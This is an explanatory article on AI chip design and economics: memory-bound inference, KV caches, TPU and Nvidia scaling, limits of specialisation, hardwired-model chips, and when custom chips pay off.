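| Conversations on the chip | Length of each (tokens) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
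|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | 73 | 73 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 35 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 128,000 | 39 | 79 |

Sharing the weights works well for short conversations, though the chip still runs at only about an eighth of its peak. Long conversations remove almost all of the benefit, because the chip has room for only two users and must read both of their caches in full for every token. Adding users doesn't help, because each cache serves only one conversation. Patel and Singh conclude that this part of the work stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

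Model developers have responded by shrinking the cache. GPT-3 had a separate key and value for each of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens in different ways, and its cache would need 19.3 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B needs a fifteenth of that because groups of heads share their keys and values. A method from the Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values into one shorter list, which makes the cache roughly a tenth the size it would be with separate keys and values for each head. Epoch AI estimates that this method also about quadruples the arithmetic for comparing tokens, which is worthwhile on a chip with idle multipliers.

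Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about 3 times in the decode phase and 1.6 to 2 times overall.

A worked example from Epoch AI shows when larger batches stop increasing throughput. In it, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 GPUs runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Producing those 1,000 tokens requires reading 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the rack, plus half a millisecond per user to read the caches. The arithmetic for both phases takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. A good operator runs the prefill of the next batch during the current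 batch's memory reads, so the total time in milliseconds is the larger of 868 + 0.5 × users and 1.5 × users. The two are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, the multipliers are fully occupied and adding users makes everyone's answers slower.

With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover drops to 130 users because the arithmetic for comparing tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length. A long, entirely new prompt can therefore reach the chip's arithmetic limit before its bandwidth limit. But an agent working through a long task adds only a little text at each step to a conversation already in the cache, so the chip reads a lot of data but does little arithmetic.

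### Memory closer to the multipliers

The simplest solution is to add more HBM, and Google has increased both HBM capacity and bandwidth per chip about tenfold since 2017. But HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* explains that HBM stacks sit next to the processor, so all their data has to cross the processor's edges, which have room for a limited number of connections. The circuits that drive those connections can draw hundreds of watts in a large package. HBM is also in short supply, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

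Some companies avoid HBM for inference and keep the model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself. Groq built such chips, and Nvidia has since bought its technology. Cerebras goes further and makes one chip out of a whole silicon wafer. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Ironwood has 128 megabytes of SRAM to feed its multipliers, so storing the 100-gigabyte model there would take about 750 Ironwoods. SRAM cells have also shrunk more slowly than other circuits. Google only quadrupled this memory between TPU v2 and Ironwood, while peak arithmetic speed rose fiftyfold.

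d-Matrix, a Californian startup, puts the memory underneath the processor instead. Data can then cross the whole surface of the chip rather than just the edges, and the distance is a few micrometres. The company claims 20 times the bandwidth of HBM for the same area and less than a tenth of the energy per gigabyte. Each card holds 32 gigabytes, much less than an HBM chip but far more than SRAM would allow. HotHardware notes that there seems to have been no live demonstration so far, so these are still a vendor's projections.

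SemiAnalysis reports that long agent conversations fill up the HBM, so operators move idle caches out of it to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives. This makes room for more conversations, but the chip has to get a cache back quickly when the agent continues.

### Links between chips

Chips can pool their memories. If eight Ironwoods each hold an eighth of the 100-billion-parameter model, all eight read their parts at the same time, and the limit for a single user rises from 73 to 584 tokens per second, ignoring the time the chips spend exchanging results. The largest models have to be split this way because they don't fit in one chip's memory. Many of them are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, but all trillion have to be in memory because the next token may need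 different ones.

An Ironwood chip has six links that together carry 600 gigabytes per second in each direction, a twelfth of its memory bandwidth. Programmers therefore divide the work so that the weights stay where they are and only the layers' outputs, which are far smaller, travel between chips. Nvidia says it connects 72 GPUs in one rack at 1,800 gigabytes per second each, but that figure adds up both directions, while Google counts one.

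Training depends on these links even more. Each chip computes corrections to the parameters from its own share of the data, and then all the chips have to combine their corrections before the next step. Google connects its chips in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join so that every row forms a ring. TPU v2 connected 256 chips in a two-dimensional torus, where each chip has four neighbours, and Ironwood connects up to 9,216 in a three-dimensional one, where each has six.

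In a grid this size, some part is often broken. Jouppi and colleagues describe a job that uses 2,048 chips and 512 host computers. If each host works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all 512 work at once only about 60% of the time. Since TPU v4, Google has handled this with optical circuit switches, which steer light between fibres using tiny movable mirrors. The chips are grouped in cubes of 4 × 4 × 4, one cube to a rack, with electrical cables inside and optical links on the six faces. If a cube fails, the switches connect a spare in its place within milliseconds. An Ironwood system can run four of these 2,048-chip jobs and still have 16 spare cubes. The switches also let Google start using each rack as soon as it is ready, whereas a TPU v3 system was unusable until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place.

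### Separate chips for training and inference

Training resembles prefill more than decode because the whole text is available in advance. The chip can process many tokens at once and use each weight thousands of times per read. A training chip therefore benefits most from fast arithmetic and good links, while memory matters most for a chip that generates text.

Google's first chip was for inference only, and most later generations handled both training and inference. For the eighth generation, Google designed a separate chip for each. OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, unveiled in June 2026, is for inference only. According to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips*, AI companies can tailor such chips closely to their own models and get more performance per watt.

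The drawback of using separate chips for training and inference is less flexibility. A company with one type of chip can use it to serve customers during the day and train at night, or move half its fleet to training for a few months. With two types, it has to guess years in advance how much of each it will want. The split makes more sense the larger and steadier the inference work is, which may explain why it has come only now that very many people use these models every day.

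### Why capacity for agents grew faster than arithmetic

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index combines a chip's rated arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, link speed, and support for low-precision formats into a single figure. Its test requests start with 262,000 tokens already in the cache, which strains memory far more than the short prompts in most older benchmarks do.

A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6 helps explain how a GB300 can count as eight H200s on this index. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and by Epoch AI's figures a conversation of this length takes up about 8.6 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves 78 per chip after the weights, enough for nine conversations on each chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves 281 per chip, enough for 32. Memory per chip has doubled, but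 the room for conversations has more than tripled because 72 chips, rather than eight, share one copy of the weights. Faster memory, links and arithmetic presumably account for the rest of the eightfold difference.

World capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in peak 8-bit arithmetic, mainly because buyers switched to this type of hardware. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents. Per unit of peak arithmetic, they therefore offer about 2.7 times as much capacity for agents as the rest of the world's chips. Google's TPUv7 contributed another 14% of the world's capacity for agents.

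Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth, but that range only accounts for uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. The index may also be inaccurate. If real software reaches half the calculated speed on every chip, the growth rate stays the same. But if it reaches a smaller share of the calculated speed on new chips than on old ones, the growth estimate of 4.6 is too high.

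Speed tests support this, though the results vary widely. Nvidia reports that the B200 had a bit more than four times the throughput of an H200 on Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model that needs only a few chips. On DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, it reports a 15-fold advantage for a GB200 rack. A benchmark by Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports its largest advantage on this test, with GB300 racks serving up to 20 times as many agents as the H200. Sellers tend to choose settings that favor their newest products, but it makes sense that the advantage is larger for big models spread over many chips, because shared memory and fast links matter most there.

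Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

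## How much more specialisation can deliver

Nvidia's K20X, a GPU from 2012, could perform about 4 trillion operations per second. Ten years later, the H100 reached 4,000 trillion by the most generous count. In his 2023 talk, Dally attributes this thousandfold gain to four causes.

| Cause | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | From 32-bit to 8-bit numbers |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | From one multiply-accumulate per instruction to whole small matrices |
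| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | From 28 to 5 nanometres |
| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips multiplications by zero |

Designers can't repeat most of these gains. Going from 32 bits to 8 halved the length of the numbers twice, and each halving improved efficiency by a factor of about four. Two more halvings would leave only 2 bits. The overhead of handling instructions is also nearly gone. It takes up 16% of the energy with the largest instruction in Dally's figures, so removing it completely would make the chip only 1.2 times as efficient.

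Sparsity helps only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and developers have to prune a model to fit that pattern. Without sparsity, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations per second, which is the rate Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalent. At that rate, the gain since 2012 is 500-fold.

Better manufacturing contributed surprisingly little, a factor of 2.5. Dally lists three steps, from 28 nanometres to 16, 7 and 5, figures that are trade names for generations of the process. Three steps would have given a factor of about 22 if Dennard scaling had continued.

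The breakdown is rough. Its factors multiply to exactly 1,000 without counting higher power consumption. Some of the gain must have come from drawing more power, since Nvidia rated the H100 at 700 watts, about three times the K20X's 235.

### Google's 3,600-fold gain

Google's largest system of linked training chips became 3,600 times as fast between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025, according to Jouppi and colleagues. The newer system has 36 times as many chips, each chip is 50 times as fast in BF16, and switching to FP8 doubles that speed.

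The table divides the same gain into efficiency and power. All figures are relative to a full TPU v2 system and use each chip's fastest format.

| System | Year | Peak speed | Peak speed per watt | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 10 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 100 | 4.9 | 20 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 350 | 5.2 | 67 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 3,600 | 29.3 | 123 |

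Peak speed grew about 2.8-fold a year, well above the "nearly 100%" annual growth in the paper's text. Efficiency rose by 53% a year and power by 83%, so Google got more of its gain from higher power use than from better efficiency.

The paper's figures don't show how much of the fiftyfold gain per chip came from extra multipliers and how much from a faster clock. It lists four 256-by-256 grids for BF16 in Ironwood, which would have to run at 4.4 billion cycles per second to reach the stated speed. The grids it lists for FP8 would need only 2.2 billion, so at least one of the counts is probably wrong. Part of the gain also comes from using more silicon, since an Ironwood chip consists of two processor dies in one package.

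### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that specialised chips still depend heavily on better transistors. There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation in hardware. Once designers have found a nearly optimal one, a chip can get faster only with more or better transistors. The wall in the title is the limit that specialised chips reach when transistors stop improving.

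The gains from specialisation are limited because, past a certain point, further specialisation takes more transistors than it saves. In an extreme case, a chip could replace a calculation with a table of all possible answers. A table for multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs 65,536 entries, but one for two 16-bit numbers needs more than 4 billion.

To separate the effects of transistors and design, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They used these to model how much work a chip should be able to do, given its manufacturing process, area, clock rate and power. They then divided the actual improvement in each kind of specialised chip by the improvement the model predicted, so a result of 1 means that better design added nothing.

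Bitcoin mining is a good test of specialisation because miners repeat one fixed calculation. In about four years, custom mining chips became 510 times as fast per square millimetre. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves only 1.7 for design, and the design factor had stopped rising in the last two years of the data. Specialisation brought a larger gain earlier, when miners switched to custom chips. The best custom chips were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary CPU and about 600 times as fast as the earliest custom chips, so the switch itself made chips roughly 1,000 times as fast per unit area, including any difference in transistors.

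The table compares this with the other cases. The last two columns show the further gains that Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected before the wall.

| Chips | Past gain in speed | Part due to design | Further gain in speed | Further gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Bitcoin miners | 510 | 1.7 | 2–20 | 1.4–5 |
| Custom video decoders | 64 | Less than 1 | 3–130 | 1.2–14 |
| GPUs running games | 16 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
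| Neural networks on FPGAs | Up to 24 | Up to 6 | 2.1–3.4 | 2.7–3.5 |

Neural networks gained the most from better chip design. The data covered only four years and came from image-recognition networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the design gains to level off as the field matured. The fastest of these chips were already ahead because they used more of the hardware, rather than because of cleverer design.

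The predictions assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process. Chipmakers have since moved on to 3 nanometres, so the limit is at least further away than the paper suggests. The ranges are wide because they cover two ways of extending the trends, one assuming that performance keeps rising in proportion to what the transistors allow and the other assuming diminishing returns.

### Did Google's chips clear the wall?

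Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have "hurdled the Accelerator Wall", citing the 3,600-fold gain. Most of that gain has little to do with the argument, which concerns how much design can get out of a given amount of silicon and power. Linking 36 times as many chips took a lot of engineering, but it doesn't make any single chip better. Each chip also draws 3.4 times as much power. Excluding these two factors leaves a 29-fold improvement in speed per watt.

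Part of the 29-fold gain comes from better transistors. Google made TPU v2 on a 16-nanometre process. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, estimates that the same circuit draws about a third as much power at 5 or 3 nanometres. If Ironwood uses one of these processes, design accounts for the remaining factor of about 10, including a factor of 2 from FP8. However, newer circuits also switch more than twice as fast. If the estimate compares circuits running at their own top speeds, better transistors account for a factor of 7 or 8, and design for only about 4.

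Both figures are higher than the 1.7 for Bitcoin miners, which gives Google's argument some support. But the part of the gain that comes from FP8 is due to a change of number format, which has its own limit. Jouppi and colleagues also write that later chips mostly have more and larger components rather than new kinds, partly because of denser transistors. This is close to what Fuchs and Wentzlaff said about mature specialised chips.

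### Separating process from architecture

*Defying Moore* directly estimates the effect of better manufacturing on neural networks. Its model splits a program's running time into three parts, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or delays limit the speed, and divides each part by its own speed-up.

A move from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits into the same area and lets them run 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because designers can attach the same HBM to an older processor. For operations limited by delays, a speed-up of about 2.6 reproduces the article's result. For a typical language model, it assumes that 64% of the time goes to arithmetic, 26% to memory and 10% to delays:

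speed-up = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The usual reading of Moore's law would suggest an eightfold speed-up over three generations. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would speed this program up by no more than 3.4 times, because memory and other delays would remain. The model predicts that Nvidia's A100 will run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, and the measured figure is 2.1. Its prediction for recommendation systems is less accurate, at 1.8 compared with a measured 1.2. BERT also doesn't generate text token by token, a process that depends even more on memory.

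The article then covers what better architecture could achieve without better transistors. Its example is Galileo, a simulated 12-nanometre chip that leaves out GPU features neural networks don't need, such as circuits for 64-bit numbers. Galileo also sends data to parts of the chip before they request it. Two versions compete with Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100 on a standard set of neural networks.

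| Comparison | Inference speed | Training speed | Inference per watt | Training per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo relative to A100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Galileo relative to H100 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

These results suggest that GPUs still waste a lot of energy. But Galileo's lead is smaller against the newer H100, which beats it at training BERT because it uses FP8. The version of Galileo that competes with the H100 already fills 830 square millimetres, the largest area that chipmakers can print as one die, so it has no room for more multipliers.

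Nobody has built Galileo, and simulations tend to leave out problems that appear in real hardware and software. Ironwood also omits much of a GPU's general-purpose circuitry, yet its throughput only roughly matched that of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in most of SemiAnalysis's tests. A factor of 3 or 4 is therefore better read as an optimistic estimate than as a forecast of how much more efficient programmable chips could become.

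### Below 8 bits

Number formats gave Nvidia its largest gain, and they are close to their limit. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so the format has to space them well. With whole numbers, for example, 1.5 rounds to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally shows that a 4-bit logarithmic format, in which each value is about 1.19 times the one before, limits the error to 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, but they make addition harder, and matrix multiplication needs both.

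Chips can also store a separate scale for each group of 16 to 64 numbers. If the largest number in a group is 0.07, a scale of 0.01 lets the whole numbers from −7 to 7 cover the group. Nvidia tested this method on a small 5-nanometre chip, which reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt when running BERT, with negligible loss of accuracy. On the same measure, Dally gives 9 trillion for the H100 with 8-bit numbers.

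The tenfold difference overstates what a full-sized product could gain. Half of the input numbers in the test were zero, and the chip ran at its lowest voltage. Lowering the voltage makes a chip more efficient, but the chip generally has to run more slowly. This chip's clock rate ranges from 152 million to 1,760 million cycles per second, so at the slowest rate it would need almost 12 times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time as at the fastest.

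There is less evidence for going below 4 bits. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Fang Li (2025) cites research in which language models with 3-bit weights lost less than 1% of their accuracy on benchmarks. But Taalas, a Canadian startup, mixed 3-bit and 6-bit weights in its first chip, and its co-founder Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* some loss of quality compared with the same model on GPUs. The company's next chips will use standard 4-bit formats. Even if 2-bit weights worked perfectly, they would only halve the data a chip has to read for each weight compared with 4-bit weights, and the conversations' caches would still take up memory.

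### Chips with one model built in

Taalas specialises its chips much further than Google or Nvidia do. It builds the weights of a single model into each chip's circuits, so the chip never has to read them from separate memory.

Fixed weights can also simplify the arithmetic, as Li explains. A general multiplier has to work for any two numbers, but a circuit that always multiplies by 0.375 only needs to add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. In binary, dividing by four or eight means shifting the digits, which takes wires but no logic. Li estimates that this circuit needs 16 logic gates instead of about 250. Weights close to zero need no circuit.

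Li projects that a chip of this kind would use 4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, about a fiftieth of the 201 a GPU uses, and that a complete system would use 10 to 15 times less energy. These figures come from a model. The only hardware test, on an FPGA, showed a 1.8-fold reduction in logic.

The GPU in this comparison also serves just one user. Reading the weight from memory accounts for 160 of its 201 picojoules. If 80 users shared each read, as in the earlier example of short conversations on an Ironwood, that part would fall to 2 picojoules and the total to 43. The saving would then be about elevenfold, and smaller still if the users also shared the energy used to move weights around the chip.

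Taalas's HC1 is a working product that runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Bajic says it generates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competitor. A reporter who tried the public demo got 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026). With one byte per weight, a conventional chip would have to read 136,000 gigabytes per second to generate 17,000 tokens per second, about 19 times Ironwood's bandwidth. Bajic also says the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as its competitors and uses a tenth of the power, but users of the demo can't check either figure.

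The HC1 needs a lot of silicon for a small model. Taalas lists its area as 815 square millimetres and its transistor count as 53 billion, or between six and seven transistors per parameter. At that density, the trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6 would fill 125 chips. Most of their circuits would be idle at any moment, because the model uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token. Taalas says its second generation will be much denser and plans to use it for a frontier model.

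Fixing the weights in hardware also doesn't reduce the work of handling the KV cache. Taalas measured its chip's speed with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, far less than the 262,000 tokens in Epoch AI's test case for agents. In Li's design, the computer's CPU handles the cache. The connection to the chip could carry 188 tokens per second, but a laptop CPU would limit the system to 10 or 20.

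The most obvious drawback is that the owner can't replace the model. The HC1 supports small sets of additional weights that adjust the model's behaviour, but a new model needs a new chip. Bajic says Taalas can turn an unfamiliar model into silicon in two months. To do so, it changes only two of the chip's metal layers. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that this helps with chips still in production but not with those already in use. An analyst quoted there advises buyers to treat the chip and the model as a single asset with a shorter life.

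A short life can cancel out much of the saving. Google assumes a life of six years when it spreads a TPU's manufacturing emissions over its use. If a fixed-weight chip costs a twentieth as much as a chip that lasts six years, but becomes obsolete after one, it is only about 3 times cheaper per year of use. Such chips therefore suit large, steady services that can keep the same model for a long time. They can't train models, because training changes the weights.

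The chip designer AMD nevertheless announced in August that it was buying Taalas and planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on certain conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). In a combined system, the GPUs could run the models that change often, and the fixed-weight chips could run the others.

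### Improvement per watt and per dollar

Jouppi and colleagues write that chip designers now care more about performance per watt than performance per dollar, because new data centres struggle to get enough electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that performance per watt was rising by about 40% a year for leading AI chips, and that performance per dollar was rising by about 30% a year.

Google's figure of 53% a year per watt is higher because it includes the switch to FP8. In BF16 alone, Ironwood is about 15 times as efficient as TPU v2, which is also a gain of 40% a year. Estimates that measure each chip in its fastest format include a gain that will end when formats stop shrinking, so estimates that hold the format constant are probably a better guide to the long run.

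The measured gain also depends on which years are compared. Peak efficiency rose by only 6% from TPU v4 to TPU v5p, then 5.6-fold from TPU v5p to Ironwood, or 2.8-fold if both are measured in BF16. Google found that electricity for TPU v5p caused about 3.7 times as much carbon dioxide per useful operation as electricity for Ironwood. If both chips ran on equally clean power, efficiency in practice rose 3.7-fold, about two-thirds of the increase in peak efficiency. One possible reason for the gap is that not all production work uses FP8.

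Performance per dollar is harder to pin down because the price of a chip includes its memory and the seller's profit as well as the cost of making the processor. A shortage can raise the price without any change in the chip. Better manufacturing used to lower the cost of each transistor reliably, but *Defying Moore* shows how little of this effect is left:

| Process | Price of a wafer | Cost per transistor |
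|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.50 |

Transistors became 38% cheaper between the 12 and 7 nanometre processes, but only 4% cheaper between 5 and 3. Newer processes still save space and make circuits faster. But a buyer who wants much more computing power for the same money now depends mainly on better designs, cheaper memory and lower profit margins.

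## When it pays a company to design its own chip

A large user of AI chips can avoid most of the seller's profit margin by designing its own. It then has to pay for the design and the software, and this fixed cost is the same whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. The project breaks even when the savings cover the fixed cost:

break-even volume = fixed cost of design and software / saving per unit of useful performance

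If a company has a fixed cost of $500 million and saves $10,000 each time its own chips match the useful performance of one bought chip, it breaks even when they match the performance of 50,000 bought chips.

The $500 million is an assumption, because companies rarely publish their design costs. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) puts the cost of a specialised chip at about $80 million on the best manufacturing process of 2018 and $30 million on an older one. The assumed figure is higher because chips have become much more complex since then and because it also has to cover several years of software work.

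AI tools may be lowering the cost of design. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom designed Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, in only nine months because they used AI to automate some of the manual work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). If such tools halved the fixed cost in the example, the break-even volume would also halve, to 25,000 units.

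### What the company saves on each unit

The saving depends on three numbers:

saving = price of the bought chip − (cost of the custom chip / its relative performance)

Suppose a seller charges $40,000 for a chip and a custom chip costs $10,000 to make. The company doesn't save the whole $30,000, because it usually hires a design partner, which also takes a profit. If the partner charges $10,000 per chip, the custom chip costs $20,000 in total. The table shows how the result depends on performance, assuming a fixed cost of $500 million.

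| Performance relative to bought chip | Cost of equal performance | Saving per unit | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $20,000 | 25,000 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $15,000 | 33,000 |
| 60% | $33,300 | $6,700 | 75,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | 0 | Never |

A custom chip with half the performance of one the company could buy never pays for itself, however many the company makes. The minimum performance needed is actually higher than 50%, because a slower chip also needs more electricity, cooling and floor space to do the same work.

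Software affects both the useful performance of a custom chip and the fixed cost of developing it. The chip needs a good compiler to translate developers' programs into efficient instructions for the hardware. A team of 300 engineers who each cost $500,000 a year would add $150 million to the annual fixed cost. Google spreads this work over many generations of chips. Jouppi and colleagues write that all its training chips have used the same compiler framework, XLA, and that the stable hardware design lets engineers reuse earlier optimisations.

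Moving existing models to a new chip costs money too. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and said in a public filing that this flexibility "took years and significant investment to build". An analyst quoted in the article says switching is especially hard for training, and that only the biggest AI companies have the resources for it.

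A company that can switch may also get a better price from its existing supplier. SemiAnalysis argues that customers gain from adopting TPUs "even before turning one on". A 1% discount on two million GPUs at $40,000 each is worth $800 million, more than the fixed cost in the example. But such discounts are private, and a buyer of that size might have received one anyway.

### The calculation with reported prices

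Public price comparisons are rough. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026), a news item that draws on forecasts by the bank UBS, gives $10,500 to $15,000 for a TPU and $40,000 to $50,000 for an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. Google's Ironwood has about 92% of Blackwell's peak 8-bit speed, so matching one Blackwell takes 1.08 Ironwoods, which would cost $11,400 to $16,300. This would save $24,000 to $39,000 for each Blackwell replaced, and a $500 million project would break even after replacing 13,000 to 21,000 of them.

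Revenue at Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, is consistent with this price. Its AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, and 73% of that came from custom AI chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Somala and You (2026) estimate in Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Dividing the custom-chip revenue by this number gives about $15,200 per TPU. The true price should be lower, because some of the revenue came from other custom chips. This check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI also uses Broadcom's quarterly accounts.

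The price may also exclude memory. CRN reports that Broadcom doesn't supply it to customers, whereas the price of an Nvidia GPU includes its HBM. If memory and other missing parts doubled the cost of a TPU, the saving per TPU in the less favourable case would fall to about $7,500. The project would then need 67,000 units to break even, which is about eight days of TPU shipments at Broadcom's current rate.

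Google says that the total cost of owning and running an Ironwood is about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Adjusted for peak speed, the saving is about 39%. This is a smaller advantage than the chip prices suggest, which makes sense because data centres, networks and electricity cost money whichever chip a company uses.

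### How fast the alternative improves

Thompson and Spanuth extend this comparison of two chips from a single moment to a period of time. In their model, a user can buy one specialised processor, whose speed stays fixed, or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose processors, each faster than the last. The user chooses whichever option does more work over the whole period.

During the best years of Moore's law, general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year. A specialised chip that started twice as fast lost its lead in less than two years, and after about three years the general-purpose processors had done as much work in total. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, catching up in total work takes about 16 years. The specialised chip can therefore cost as much as 16 years of upgrades and still be worth buying, so its designer can spread the fixed cost over far fewer chips.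 Thompson and Spanuth calculate these break-even volumes:

| Speed relative to a general-purpose processor | Chips needed at 48% yearly progress | Chips needed at 8% yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

A company that needed about 80,000 chips could once justify designing its own only if they were 100 times as fast as a CPU. After CPU progress slowed, they only had to be twice as fast.

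These volumes don't carry over directly to today's AI companies, which would otherwise use GPUs rather than CPUs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that GPU performance per dollar had improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, GPUs overtake a custom chip with a 25% lead within a year, and they match the total work done by one with a twofold lead in less than five years. A six-month delay in a chip project reduces the chip's performance relative to GPUs by about 12%.

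Thompson and Spanuth also write that a calculation suits specialized hardware when many of its steps can run in parallel, it follows a regular pattern, it needs little memory access for each operation, and it tolerates low precision. Training a neural network meets all four criteria. Generating text for a single user needs much more memory access for each operation, which helps explain why newer inference chips differ so much in their memory.

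Users with too little demand to justify a custom chip stay on general-purpose hardware, as do groups of small users who can't coordinate an order. Thompson and Spanuth suggest that cloud companies can help by paying for a specialised chip and renting it out, and Google and Amazon now do this.

### The risk that models change

Jouppi and colleagues estimate that it takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install an accelerator, so a company has to guess which models it will be running then and for several years afterwards. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites a talk by Google's Jeff Dean for the claim that hardware only pays if its use lasts more than three years.

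The break-even calculation can include the risk of failure. The company pays the fixed cost in any case but gets the savings only if the chip turns out to be useful. With a one-in-three chance of failure, a project that would otherwise break even at 50,000 units needs a planned volume of 75,000 to break even on average.

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that hardware also influences which models people develop. In what she calls the hardware lottery, a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were poor at large matrix multiplications. Researchers later found that GPUs, developed for video games, were good at them. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later,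 another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Specialised chips could make it harder for unusual new ideas to succeed. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise rotated objects in images better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its operations are not ordinary matrix multiplications. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such claims are hard to test.

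Google's record seems at first to answer this worry, because its TPUs performed well when transformers replaced simple networks as their main workload. Transformers already made up 21% of Google's production workload 15 months after the paper that introduced them. An accelerator takes two to three years to build, so Google must have run transformers on chips it had designed before it knew they would matter.

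This shows that the chips could adapt, but it doesn't rule out a hardware lottery. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTMs in Google's 2015 tests, have fallen to less than 0.5% of the work. They read a sequence one step at a time, which leaves many of the multipliers idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Researchers could therefore train transformers on far more data with the same chips, which must have helped transformers replace recurrent networks. Transformers also had this advantage on GPUs, which work best on large matrix multiplications too.

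Google made one important exception, for its recommendation systems, which look up entries scattered across huge tables. A systolic array does this badly, so Google added a small separate processor, the SparseCore, that takes up about 5% of the chip. As transformers took over, engineers gave the SparseCores new work, such as combining results from many chips. Unlike Google's recommendation systems, capsule networks had no large business that depended on them.

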